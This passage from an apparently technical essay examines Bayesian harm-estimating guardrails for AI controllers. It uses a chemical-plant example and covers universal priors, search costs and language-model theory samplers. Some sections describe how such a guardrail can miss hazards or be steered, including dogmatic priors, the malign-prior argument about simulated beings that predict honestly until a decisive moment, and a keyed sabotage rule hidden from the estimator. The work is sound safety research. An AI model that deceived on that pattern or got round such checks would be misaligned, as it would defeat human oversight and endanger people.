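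The remaining errors are also likely to occur where they do the most harm. Data from ordinary batches rules out theories that are wrong about ordinary batches. After ten years, the theories that still have posterior weight differ mostly about situations the plant has never been in, such as the full dose. A controller that searches many proposals for a productive one that passes the filter makes this worse, because the search favors proposals whose risk the estimator has underestimated.

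The bound may be uninformative for short records. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence has more bits than the sequence has steps, the bound allows an error at every step. If the shortest program for a source is 1,000 bits long and ten batches arrive each day, the bound allows an error on every batch for the first hundred days.

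### Choosing a universal machine is choosing a prior

The length in bits of the clause about heat depends on the language in which the estimator writes its theories. For the universal mixture, that language is the universal machine. If machine U can imitate machine V after reading a c-bit code, a theory that takes ℓ bits on V takes at most ℓ + c bits on U. By dominance, U's mixture then gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability V's mixture does. Leike concludes that prediction works on any universal machine, because switching machines changes the number of wrong guesses about a deterministic sequence only by a constant.

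This constant matters a lot when the data can't separate two theories. If U needs c bits to simulate V, and V needs c′ bits to simulate U, the gap between the theories' lengths can change by as much as c + c′ bits when the estimator switches from one machine to the other. At the plant, a one-bit change was enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

The choice of prior weights is almost unrestricted. Wood and colleagues prove that every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so choosing a machine is the same as choosing prior weights, with the technical condition that a program can approximate the weights from below. Leike and Hutter build bad priors by shrinking any universal mixture and giving the freed weight to a favorite theory, which produces another universal mixture. One universal prior can therefore give 99 percent to the leveling-off version while another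 gives 99 percent to the runaway version, and all the theorems about prediction hold for both. After ten years of batches, the risk of the full dose is near 1 percent under the first prior and near 50 percent under the second.

The usual reply, that enough data will outweigh the constant, holds only for theories that forecast the batches differently, as when the reaction theory overcame its 20-bit handicap against the sticking valve. A batch that two theories forecast identically carries no evidence between them, so the handicap between them is the same after a million such batches. This is consistent with the theorem that universal mixtures converge, because their forecasts converge on the batches that the plant runs, and the plant doesn't run the full dose.

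Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case of this problem for the idealized agent AIXI, using any computable policy and a small number ε. They define a punishing world that behaves as the mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This world gets a weight of ½, and the original mixture gets ε/2. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so the posterior of the punishing world stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent when ε = 0.01.

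The agent then expects a reward of less than 0.01, out of a possible 1, from any deviation. As long as it expects more than that from following the policy, it never deviates, so it never collects the evidence that would show there is no punishment. They call this a dogmatic prior. The policy can be anything, including dosing both additives every morning. The machine that defines this prior doesn't look especially strange, since by their count it can run an ordinary universal machine's programs with about seven extra bits.

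Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" from a machine that reads a string of m bits before each program and uses it to scramble the agent's first m actions. Every scrambling pattern has equal weight, so the resulting mixture's predictions for the first m observations don't depend on the actions. For those m steps, a guardrail that compares the odds of harm with and without an action would find no difference and approve every action. At one action per batch, ten years corresponds to m = 36,500. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits.

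A definition of a natural machine would help. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from the lengths of the codes by which machines imitate one another, looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short codes. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. An agent can also escape the influence of its prior by exploring. One exploring agent that they discuss approaches the best achievable reward on average whichever machine is chosen, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

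The dogmatic prior is an adversarial construction that nobody would choose on purpose. The problem ordinarily arises because someone has to pick a language for the theories at the plant. A system whose language has a short word for a runaway reaction, as chemists' language does, would get the dose right, but a system without such a word could get it wrong with the same guarantees.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

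In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might contain theories in which intelligent beings deliberately match the data. Xu (2020) develops this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program that simulates an entire universe gets a large weight. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Xu guesses that it would take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading bits off the grid.

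Beings in such a universe might work out that predictors elsewhere use a universal prior, and that one of its theories makes predictions by reading certain cells of their universe. They could fill those cells with correct predictions until an important decision comes up, then switch to whatever prediction serves their goals. At the plant, this theory would match the whole record and then assign a low risk to the full dose because those beings wanted the tank to burst.

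This is a special case of two theories that agree on the past data and differ at the decision. A theory with an added clause such as "predict falsely on the day of the dose" needs extra bits to encode that clause. The simulated beings, however, choose when to predict falsely, so their program contains no such clause. Xu uses this argument to answer the objection that a malign theory must be longer than an honest one.

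The argument also needs the beings' theory to compete with the true one, and this part rests on guesses. Xu supposes that the beings care only about predictors whose machine gives their universe a short program, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about the one decision in a thousand that matters. They can concentrate their predictions on those cases, which gains their theory 30 to 40 bits of prior. The choice of machine has an even larger effect. A program for the Game of Life takes from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, a difference of 720 bits.

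Critics reply that simulating other universes in order to influence them would take a lot of computation, and that beings with opposite goals might cancel out one another's influence. Xu answers that the amount of computation is fixed while the targets are many, and that the shortest universe might have most of the influence because weight falls exponentially with length. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a more basic objection. If the best available reasoning gives weight to the idea that we live in a simulation, then we should too, and the prior is correct rather than under attack. Wyeth held this view and has since partly given it up.

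The loss bound keeps such beings from steering the predictor for long, because they lose posterior weight as soon as it observes that a prediction was false. But one false prediction may be enough for them if it results in a burst tank.

Running time is a stronger reason not to overstate the argument. No estimator at a chemical plant can simulate a universe for long enough that intelligent life evolves, so it can't use that program as a working theory. At most, it could reason about such beings in the abstract, and its designers could decide how much weight to give that reasoning. A corroded cable is much more likely than such beings to give the estimator a theory that fits the record but misjudges the dose.

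Bengio and colleagues address the related worry that the posterior might itself be a malicious agent. They argue that it can contain models of malicious agents without being one, because conditioning on data gives it no goals for its own outputs. If a model of a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by querying the Predictor's explanations of the data. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because the posterior would assign high probability to the harm the agent does. A malicious process hidden in the network's weights would instead be a departure from the posterior, and the training objective penalizes such departures.

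The point about caution holds for a saboteur who works at the plant, because a theory that includes the saboteur predicts a burst and so raises the risk estimate. It fails for the simulated beings, because the danger comes from what their theory leaves out. That theory gives the full dose a low risk, so the more posterior probability it has, the lower the estimate. Asking for explanations is more promising, since an auditor would notice a theory in which someone is simulating the plant, if the theory is explicit enough to read.

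The paper's reply also relies on a neutral prior, such as one that favors short descriptions. But every prior that Leike and Hutter construct, including the one that puts 99 percent on a dogma, favors short descriptions on some machine, so favoring short descriptions doesn't alone make a prior neutral. Someone could also engineer the prior or the data collection to steer the posterior toward harm. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate concern, which their safety theorem doesn't address.

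## What it costs to find the right theory

An estimator can weigh only the theories it has written down. The space of all programs contains the rule that the plant's two additives react, and Bayes' rule would give it the right weight. But the estimator has to find that rule among all the other programs before the controller opens the valves. The loss bounds for the universal mixture ignore this search, because the mixture sums over every program with no limit on computation.

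### Blind draws and Levin search

The simplest search draws programs at random from the length prior and scores each one against the plant's record. Each draw produces a particular K-bit program with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so finding it takes about 2ᴷ draws on average. The expected number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the program's length, while the bound on the mixture's extra loss grows only linearly. A 300-bit source adds at most 300 bits to the mixture's total loss, but this search needs about 2³⁰⁰ draws to find it.

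Some of the drawn programs will run for a very long time or forever, so the search also has to divide its time among them. Leonid Levin published a method for this in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with the case of two programs that might solve a problem. Running both at half speed until one gives an answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin search extends this to all programs and gives each program of length ℓ a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. A program of that length that needs t steps then finishes after about 2ˡ × t steps in total.

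An ordinary computer can do this in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, where l is the program's length in bits. A 20-bit program that needs about a million (2²⁰) steps therefore finishes in phase 40. The first 40 phases take at most 2⁴¹ steps in total, so restarting the programs in each phase only doubles the number of steps.

Suppose that checking one theory against the plant's record takes a million steps.

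| Length of the theory | Total steps | At a billion steps per second | At 10¹⁸ steps per second (a large supercomputer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10¹² | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 50 bits | 10²¹ | 36,000 years | 19 minutes |
| 300 bits | 2 × 10⁹⁶ | 6 × 10⁷⁹ years | 6 × 10⁷⁰ years |

At eight bits per character, 50 bits is about six characters of text and 300 bits is about 37. The supercomputer is a billion times faster than the ordinary machine, but in the same time it reaches theories only 30 bits longer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies this huge constant factor as what limits the method in practice.

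The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* removes the factor 2ˡ from the running time by searching through proofs as well as programs. It runs a program for long only if it has a proof that the program solves the problem within a certain time. The exponential time then goes into finding the proof. This doesn't help the plant, since no proof can show that a theory about a tank is true.

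Even plain Levin search assumes that the searcher can recognize the answer. Someone who guesses a password knows at once whether it works. A theory of warm batches gets a score, but no score can rule out a better theory. Even after the search finds the sticking valve, it can't tell that it has the right theory, so it continues until the computing time runs out.

### The link to one-way functions

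Blind search makes no use of what the data might show about the form of the theory. A cleverer method might infer the theory from the data, but whether any efficient method can do this for every source depends on cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Most modern cryptography needs such functions. In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) concluded that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". They use "universal extrapolation" to mean a fast method for estimating the next value of almost any sequence generated by a fast but unknown process.

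If one-way functions exist, they defeat every such method. Any one-way function can be used to build a short program that takes a secret key and produces output no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits, including a 128-bit key, decides which batches at the plant run warm. The universal mixture predicts every batch correctly after at most 1,000 mistakes. A fast predictor does no better than guessing, however many batches it sees, even though the true theory is in the hypothesis space with a respectable prior. Trying every key would take about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ keys per second.

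If there are no one-way functions, fast extrapolation is possible. It is easy to compute what a random program prints within a fixed number of steps. Without one-way functions, it would also be easy to go in reverse, from an output to a random program that prints it, at least for typical outputs. Doing this for the plant's record amounts to drawing a program from the posterior, and running that program further gives a forecast.

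Impagliazzo and Levin left out the details, and Hirahara and Nanashima gave a full proof in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Their learner needs a number of observations proportional to s/(ε²δ), where s is the length of the hidden information in bits, ε is the tolerated forecast error and δ is the share of forecasts allowed to exceed it. For 1,000 hidden bits and ε = δ = 0.1, this is a million observations, times a constant. The plant would need 274 years to run a million batches.

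The guarantee holds on average, and Hirahara and Nanashima describe the exceptions in terms of computational depth. A record's depth is the number of extra bits needed to describe it when a computer must be able to unpack the description quickly, compared with having no time limit. Their method's running time grows exponentially with this depth. Fast processes rarely produce deep data, since the probability of a depth of k bits falls as 2⁻ᵏ. But some sources produce records that are as deep as they are long, and on these the method is no faster than brute force.

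Conditioning on data is the hard part. Sampling from a time-limited universal distribution only requires running random programs for a fixed time, and *Learning with Simulators* (2026) builds a learner on such samples, which avoids computing their probabilities. Sampling only programs that agree with the observed data is much harder, and Hirahara and Nanashima assume that one-way functions don't exist in order to do it. Measuring simplicity is hard for the same reason. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that fast universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when no fast method can reliably compute the length of the shortest fast program for a typical string.

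Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, extend the positive result to every fast source, deep or not, under the stronger assumption that a fast algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest fast program for any string. The number of observations must still be well above the number of bits in the source's description.

Hirahara and Nanashima also give a method that needs no unproven assumption. It treats all but the last few bits of the record as background information, draws random programs that can read this background, and keeps the first one whose output begins with those last few bits. Because these bits are few, it finds a match quickly. For any family of bit sequences on which some fast predictor achieves a fixed accuracy, a version of this method achieves it too. They warn that a large hidden constant may make it too slow to use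 in practice, which is also the weakness of Levin search. The method also forecasts only the next bit of a sequence like those it has seen, and the plant's record contains no full dose.

### What the results of 2026 change

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but in late 2026 AI systems were settling related old problems. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs about VP versus VNP. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The article also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were holding back major cryptographic results.

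On December 2, three US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

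None of this makes universal extrapolation feasible. Breaking a few ciphers rules out some candidates for one-way functions, but the theorem requires every easily computed function to be easy to reverse. A proof that P differs from NP, which Aaronson thinks is not far off, would not settle the question either. It would still allow Pessiland, Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which many problems in NP are hard on typical instances but one-way functions do not exist. Showing that universal extrapolation is feasible would require a proof that there are no one-way functions. A proof that P equals NP would imply this, though the resulting algorithm could be too slow to use. The reasonable working assumption is still that one-way functions exist and that no fast method finds the theory behind every source.

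How much this matters for a harm estimator depends on what causes the harm. The rule governing a chemical reaction isn't hidden behind a key, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the estimator to miss it. But an opponent can hide a rule that way. Suppose someone tampers with the controller so that it opens both valves when a keyed function of the date gives a certain value. This rule takes a few hundred bits to write and is in the space of programs, but nobody can find it from the controller's past behavior, so the estimator would have to read the controller's code.

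### Why a sampler doesn't notice what it misses

Bengio's plan replaces the search through programs with a neural network that learns to draw theories in proportion to their posterior. This is called amortized inference, because the training is expensive and each later draw is cheap. One common design is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which writes a theory one symbol at a time. If there is only one way to write each theory, a standard training rule penalizes the network for a theory τ by

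$$\text{loss}(\tau) = \left(\ln\frac{Z\,q(\tau)}{P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)}\right)^{2}$$

where q(τ) is the probability that the network writes τ, and the denominator is the theory's score, its prior times the probability it gave to the data. Z is a number that the network learns along the way, its estimate of the sum of the scores of all theories. If the loss is zero for every theory, then q is exactly the posterior.

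In ordinary training, the network itself writes the theories that enter this formula. Suppose the plant's network has learned to write the reaction theory only once in a trillion draws, and the record again has three warm batches.

| Theory | Score | True posterior | Network's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.00089 | 7.2% | 12.3% | 0 |
| Sticking valve | 0.00634 | 51.3% | 87.7% | 0 |
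| Additives react | 0.00512 | 41.5% | 10⁻¹² | about 745 |

The network gives the no-fault and valve theories probabilities in the right ratio, and its Z is the sum of their two scores, about 0.0072, so its loss on both is exactly zero. Its loss on the reaction theory is enormous, but it would generate that theory only once in a trillion draws, so that loss adds less than a billionth to the average. The training curve looks like complete success, and the harm estimate for the full dose is 1 percent.

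The only sign of the error is that the network's Z is 41.5 percent below the correct value of about 0.0123. In a large space, though, nobody knows the correct Z, because computing it means adding up the scores of all theories, including the missing ones.

Bengio suggests that such a system could keep drawing theories after deployment, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches further before a move, and use the draws to estimate its own error. This improves the estimate for theories that the network already writes. But a thousand more draws from the network in the table have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the reaction.

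### Exploring the space of theories

Training on the missing theory once would be enough to expose the error. The training rule can compare the network's probability with a score for any theory, whatever its source, and a loss of 745 would push the network strongly toward the reaction theory. One can therefore train the network on theories from another generator that explores more widely. This is called off-policy training, a term from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from actions it would not have chosen itself. Bengio proposes exploring only among theories, which takes computing time but puts no tanks at risk.

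One way to explore is to flatten the network's probabilities by taking their square roots and rescaling them. This raises the chance of drawing the reaction theory from one in a trillion to about one in 1.3 million. Flattening works well in a space with only three theories, but in a large space it also raises the chances of billions of useless theories, which take up most of the extra draws.

Another way is to sample some training theories directly from the length prior. If one draw in ten comes from the prior, a theory of K bits appears about once in 10 × 2ᴷ draws. Every theory can then be found in principle, but one that the network never generates is found no faster than by blind search. A 40-bit theory takes about 10¹³ draws, and a 300-bit theory will in practice never appear.

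Exploration takes far fewer tries if partly correct theories already fit the data better. Suppose that a 40-bit theory consists of four pieces of 10 bits, and each piece improves the fit. A search that keeps the best theory so far and varies it needs about a thousand tries per piece, or roughly 4,000 in all, whereas a blind search needs about a trillion. The general reaction theory might well be reachable this way, because linking warm batches to the first additive already explains part of the record, and adding the second additive explains more.

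Adding the clause that makes the reaction run away at full dose lowers a theory's score. The plant has only ever mixed trace amounts, so the clause makes the theory longer without improving its fit. A search guided by the score will move away from the clause. Exploration therefore helps least with theories that differ from the leading one only in what they predict about untried actions, and those are the theories the harm estimate depends on.

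In the 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues, a learned component called the Explainer proposes a small set of statements that might bear on each query. The Predictor estimates how probable they are and averages over them. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, queries on which the Predictor is highly confident but the true posterior isn't become vanishingly rare, though they don't specify how much is enough. They describe their framework as turning generalization into an optimization problem, since the Predictor approaches its target with more computing and no further data. Missing a theory is then an optimization failure, and the training loss may not reveal it.

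### Coverage where the posterior is known

Measuring how much a sampler misses requires the true posterior, and for an arbitrary set of theories that generally means scoring every one. The exploding-bandit experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* has only 1,024 hidden lists, few enough to score them all. With a high threshold α, its guardrail works like a sampler that draws only the most probable theories, and it usually underestimated the risk of the arms most likely to explode.

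One can see why at the start of an episode, before any data have arrived, when all 1,024 lists are equally probable. If α is 1, the guardrail considers only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. An arm whose true average payoff is 4 has a 46 percent chance of exploding, but about two-thirds of the lists predict a lower payoff for that arm and so underestimate its risk.

A rule removed the theories in this experiment, so it measures how missing theories affect a harm estimate, not how often a trained network misses them. A network could easily pass a test on the same space, since uniform random draws would find all 1,024 lists after about 7,700 tries on average. In a space of 2⁴⁰ theories, the same would take about 3 × 10¹³ tries. The measurement requires a known posterior, which is available only when the space is small enough that a sampler need not miss any theories.

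For larger spaces, engineers could test the sampler on a known hazard. They could remove every document about a past accident from the system's training data, show the system the plant records from before the accident, and count how often the sampler proposes the true cause. The result would apply only to the kinds of hazard they thought to hide.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists estimating posteriors efficiently and finding a cautious theory at run time as open problems. It cites work on amortized inference over causal graphs and in language models as a reason to think efficient estimation is feasible.

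### Searching for theories that predict harm

A harm estimator doesn't need every plausible theory. It needs the ones that predict harm from the proposed action, and Bengio suggests sampling those directly. The sampler's target becomes the probability of a theory given the data and given that the action causes harm:

$$P(\tau\mid \text{harm},a,D) = \frac{P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\tau,a,D)}{P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)}.$$

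This imitates a person who hesitates because a bad but plausible scenario comes to mind.

Suppose the reaction theory has a posterior of 0.1 percent, and all the other theories give the full dose the ordinary 1 percent risk. An ordinary sampler draws the reaction theory about once in a thousand draws. The harm-directed sampler draws it about once in 21, because the theory assigns a risk fifty times as high as the others do. If the plant's ordinary risk were one in a million, the reaction theory would make up 99.8 percent of the harm-directed draws.

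The method can multiply a theory's chances by at most the ratio of the harm the theory predicts to the average predicted harm. At the plant this ratio is about 48, which is equivalent to 5.6 bits of search. With an ordinary risk of one in a million, the method could reduce the search by up to about 20 bits. That helps if a theory is nearly within reach, but a theory 250 bits out of reach would remain so.

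Bengio's decision rule allows a narrower search because it depends only on whether any single theory's posterior times its predicted harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, only a theory with a posterior above 5 percent can trigger a refusal, and at most 19 theories can have a posterior that high. It is hard to show that the search hasn't missed one of them.

The best outcome would be a proof that no such theory exists. Bengio mentions his collaborator David Dalrymple's proposal to have a neural network construct a branch-and-bound certificate. Branch and bound splits the space into groups, calculates the highest value any member of each group could have, and discards the groups that can't reach the threshold. The length prior immediately gives a crude bound, since a theory's score can't exceed its prior. After three warm batches, this bound rules out every theory much longer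 than ten bits.

But as the record grows, its probability falls even under a theory with the correct rate, and the crude bound weakens. For a year of batches, 80 percent of them warm, that probability is about 2⁻²⁶³⁵. A longer theory that lists every batch in order gives the record a probability of 1. To certify the dose, the proof would therefore have to deal with every theory up to a length of more than 2,600 bits. Better bounds for whole groups of theories could shorten this work, but finding them is a research problem.

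If a heuristic search replaces the proof, its failure to find a dangerous theory is reassuring only to the extent that the search is good. Bengio notes that a theory missing from the network's posterior is also missing from its harm-directed draws, because the same network produces both. He takes some comfort in this because, if that network also proposes the actions, it can't plan an action around a theory that its own safety check lacks. At the plant, however, a separate controller proposes the dose to raise output, and it can burst the tank without any theory of the reaction.

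### Starting from what people have written

Bengio also suggests seeding the system with theories that people have already put forward, so that a program can cite a theory instead of restating it. Naming one of 10⁸ documents takes log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits, however long the document is.

This makes the search much shorter. No computer could find a 300-bit theory by exhaustive search, but one could go through a list of 10⁸ documents. If turning a document into a theory and scoring it took one second, a thousand machines would finish the list in 28 hours. The data would then rule out the bad theories, and Bengio expects this to eliminate conspiracy theories.

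Bengio suggests that such a system might achieve an approximate guarantee relative to people. The network could still miss theories, but only "theories that humans also miss". If somebody would have predicted harm from a theory in the corpus that fits the data, the system would predict it too. One condition is that engineers can translate human theories into the system's own language for theories.

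This could be enough for the plant, since chemists have recorded a great many dangerous mixtures. A single document might state that these two additives react and that heat speeds up the reaction. If so, the estimator can specify the theory in 27 bits, with no extra bits for the clause about heat. Adding that clause could never have improved the theory's fit to the plant's own record.

The guarantee weakens if the hazard follows only from two documents together. One paper might report that the first additive releases an acid when warm, and another that this acid makes the second additive decompose. A chemist who knew both papers could predict the accident, but an exhaustive search through single documents would not. There are 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of documents, so specifying a pair takes 53 bits, and the thousand machines would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. A practical search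 therefore needs some way to guess which papers belong together.

Bengio and colleagues build a version of seeding into the 2026 design. Whenever a source in the training data asserts something, the Explainer must include the truth of that assertion among its possible explanations, so the claim is considered during training where it occurs. This doesn't ensure that the Explainer will propose the same claim years later, when a controller asks about a dose, because for each query it proposes only a small set of statements that it has learned to treat as relevant.

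People have also missed some hazards, at least in the public literature, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026. An estimator that knew only what people had published would have had little reason to warn against relying on the affected systems. Harms of this kind may become more common as AI systems propose actions based on their own discoveries, such as a compound that no chemist has described.

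### Absent and unreachable theories under the same budget

A supercomputer that runs 10¹⁸ steps per second and spends a million steps on each theory can score about 3 × 10¹⁹ theories in a year, enough to cover every theory up to about 64 bits long. A blind search of this size has about a 10⁻⁷¹ chance of drawing one particular 300-bit theory. If the reaction theory is that long and nothing guides the search, the estimator will report a 1 percent risk and approve the dose, just as the two-theory estimator did. For a fixed amount of computing, a theory that the search can't reach has the same effect on the decision as a theory with a prior of zero.

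Finding the reaction theory takes an astronomical number of steps, but scoring it takes a million. If someone enters the theory into the estimator with the larger space, the estimator can calculate the theory's posterior at once. With the priors from the three-theory plant, the harm estimate rises from 1 to 21 percent after three warm batches. The two-theory estimator gives the same theory a prior of zero, so its estimate stays at 1 percent.

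More computing also helps only if the hypothesis space contains the theory. Each doubling of the computation lets a blind search reach theories one bit longer, so reaching the 300-bit theory would take about 235 more doublings. A hint, which might come from a chemist, a document or a language model, helps far more. If it supplies 260 of the 300 bits, the supercomputer can find the remaining 40 in about a second.

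The owner of the two-theory estimator can add the reaction to the list, so the gap between the two designs is smaller in practice than in theory. But the owner then has to set the new theory's prior probability after seeing three warm batches, and that choice can produce almost any risk estimate. A space of all programs sets this prior by the theory's length in a language that somebody chose before the batches ran.

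In both cases the warning has to come from outside the estimator's own search. If a chemist tells the operators before the dose that the additives react, the larger estimator can take that theory into account in about a millisecond on an ordinary computer, but the smaller one will keep approving the dose until someone adds the theory to its list.

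## Language models as a source of candidate theories

A language model trained on chemistry papers could supply the hint that the plant's estimator lacks. If an operator asks it why batches with traces of two named additives keep running warm, it may well answer that the additives react. Since 2023, several researchers have built systems in which a language model writes candidate theories as sentences or short programs, and ordinary code scores each one against the data. These systems use the scored list in place of the posterior.

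### Scoring a finite list

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind to model how people learn concepts from a few examples. One test is the number game, in which a player sees some members of a hidden set, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges whether other numbers belong to it. An ideal Bayesian learner would sum over every concept C that anyone could describe:

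$$P(x \in C \mid X) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid X)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]$$

Here X stands for the examples, and the last factor is 1 if x fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The sum has infinitely many terms. Ellis therefore shows the examples to a language model, has it write up to a hundred descriptions, removes the duplicates and sums over that list alone, with weights

$$w_C = \frac{P(C)\,P(X \mid C)}{\sum_{C' \in \text{list}} P(C')\,P(X \mid C')}.$$

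To get the likelihood, a program works out which numbers from 1 to 100 fit each description. "Powers of two" covers six numbers if we start at 2, and "even numbers" covers fifty. If four examples are drawn at random from the numbers a description covers, and all four are powers of two, they are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". We would then conclude that 24 almost certainly doesn't belong to the set if both descriptions are on the list with equal priors, but that it almost certainly does if the language model writes only "even numbers".

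As Ellis notes, the finite sum is a good approximation only if the list holds much of the posterior. Let m be the share it holds. For a harm estimator, the exact risk is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) = m \times (\text{risk from the list}) + (1-m) \times (\text{risk from everything else}).$$

After three warm batches at the plant, a list that omits the reaction theory covers 58.5 percent of the posterior and gives a risk of 1 percent instead of 21 percent. The weights on the list always add up to 1, so you can't tell from them that a theory is missing.

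In the number game, 50 to 100 proposals were enough to closely match the average judgments of eight people. Descriptions that the model wrote without seeing the examples matched those judgments poorly. Ellis also tested 112 logical concepts about colored shapes. With 100 proposals per batch of examples, the system explained 81 percent of the variation in people's answers, slightly more than a conventional program search that made about a billion proposals.

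Natural language can also express concepts that the program search could not. Ellis asked people and both systems to learn two more concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". The program search combined 28 building blocks that the dataset's creator had picked, and no combination of them expresses either concept, so more searching would not have helped. The language-model system learned the majority color concept after two batches of examples, as people did, and the least common color concept after four, one more than people needed.

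### Revising the list after each experiment

If the model lists its theories only once, it's possible that none will fit the later data. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) keep a small pool of rules and revise it as results come in. They use a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that carry a population of weighted guesses from one observation to the next. After each experiment, the language model GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit worst and keeps the best ones unchanged. The code then reweights the rules by their fit to all the results so far, copies the high-weight rules and drops the low-weight ones.

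Their weights also divide by the probability that the language model would write the rule, so a rule gets no extra weight for being easy to come up with. They prove that the weights, before the code rescales them to add up to 1, are right on average over many runs. That can be true even if nearly every run misses a theory. Suppose the model writes the reaction theory once in a million tries. When the theory does appear, the division multiplies its weight by a million, which makes the average over many millions of runs correct. An operator who runs the system once will still almost certainly get 1 percent.

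The main test is based on Zendo, a game in which players try to work out a hidden rule for arrangements of colored blocks. A player sees one arrangement that obeys the rule, builds seven more and learns whether each obeys it, and then judges whether eight new ones do. A player who guesses gets four right on average.

| Player | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| A language model playing directly | 4.60 |
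| People | 5.26 |
| A list of rules written in one go, then scored | 6.01 |
| A pool of rules revised after every experiment | 6.55 |

In a second game, the player has to find out which objects make a machine produce a sound. The revised pool got every answer right in 7 of 20 tasks, compared with 2 for the list written in one go and none for the language model playing directly. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a near-term filter that would adapt current language models. These results are a reason to have such a filter write out its theories and score them before it answers.

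Both list-based methods score rules in the same way, so the gain from revision must come from better candidates, or from the better experiments they lead to. For the 13 tasks that the revised pool didn't solve, we can't tell from the score whether the right rule was ever in the pool. The same is true of "the majority of blocks is red", a rule that Piriyakulkij and colleagues added to Zendo. The rule is easy to state in words, though an earlier formal language designed for the game can't express it. The system learned it only 30 to 40 percent of the time, about as often as people did. In a game without noise, the true rule fits every result, so it can lose only to other rules that also fit every result. In each failure, then, either the model never wrote the true rule or seven experiments didn't rule out the other rules that fit.

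The pool also determines which experiments the system runs, because the system picks the experiment whose result should change the weights most. Replacing these choices with random experiments lowered the Zendo score from 6.55 to 5.84, and letting the language model choose experiments on its own lowered it to 4.72. But an experiment is informative only if the listed theories predict different results. At the plant, the no-fault and sticking-valve theories both predict that mixing the additives in a flask does nothing, so this method would never suggest trying it, even though the experiment would reveal the missing theory.

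### The Verbalized Particle Posterior

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) starts from verbalized machine learning (Xiao et al., 2025), in which one language model applies a rule written in words to each input and another looks at the mistakes and rewrites the rule. Each run ends with a single rule, whose quality depends heavily on luck. On one dataset generated by a straight line, five runs ended with squared errors between 14.5 and 48.3.

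Zhang and colleagues keep ten rules instead of one. The rewriting model produces them from the same neutral prompt (such as "You are designed to do regression") and the same first examples, with a different amount of randomness each time. Training then goes through the data in batches of ten examples. In a yes-or-no task, each right answer multiplies a rule's likelihood by 0.95 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.05, so getting an answer wrong instead of right divides the likelihood by 19. For numerical predictions, the likelihood falls as the squared error grows.

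One version of the method decides after each rewrite whether to keep the new rule. It adapts the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which accepts a move from rule θ to rule θ′ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(D\mid\theta')}{P(D\mid\theta)} \times \frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)} \times \frac{q(\theta\mid\theta')}{q(\theta'\mid\theta)}\right)$$

where q(θ′|θ) is the probability that the model rewrites θ as θ′. The middle ratio is the prior's contribution, and the last one compensates for the model's habits in rewriting. With all three, the rules that a long run visits follow the posterior exactly. Zhang and colleagues have no way to calculate the probability that a language model writes a whole text, so they drop the last two ratios. They compute the remaining one on the current batch only. A new rule that makes no more mistakes on the batch than the old one always replaces it, and one that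 makes a single extra mistake replaces it one time in 19.

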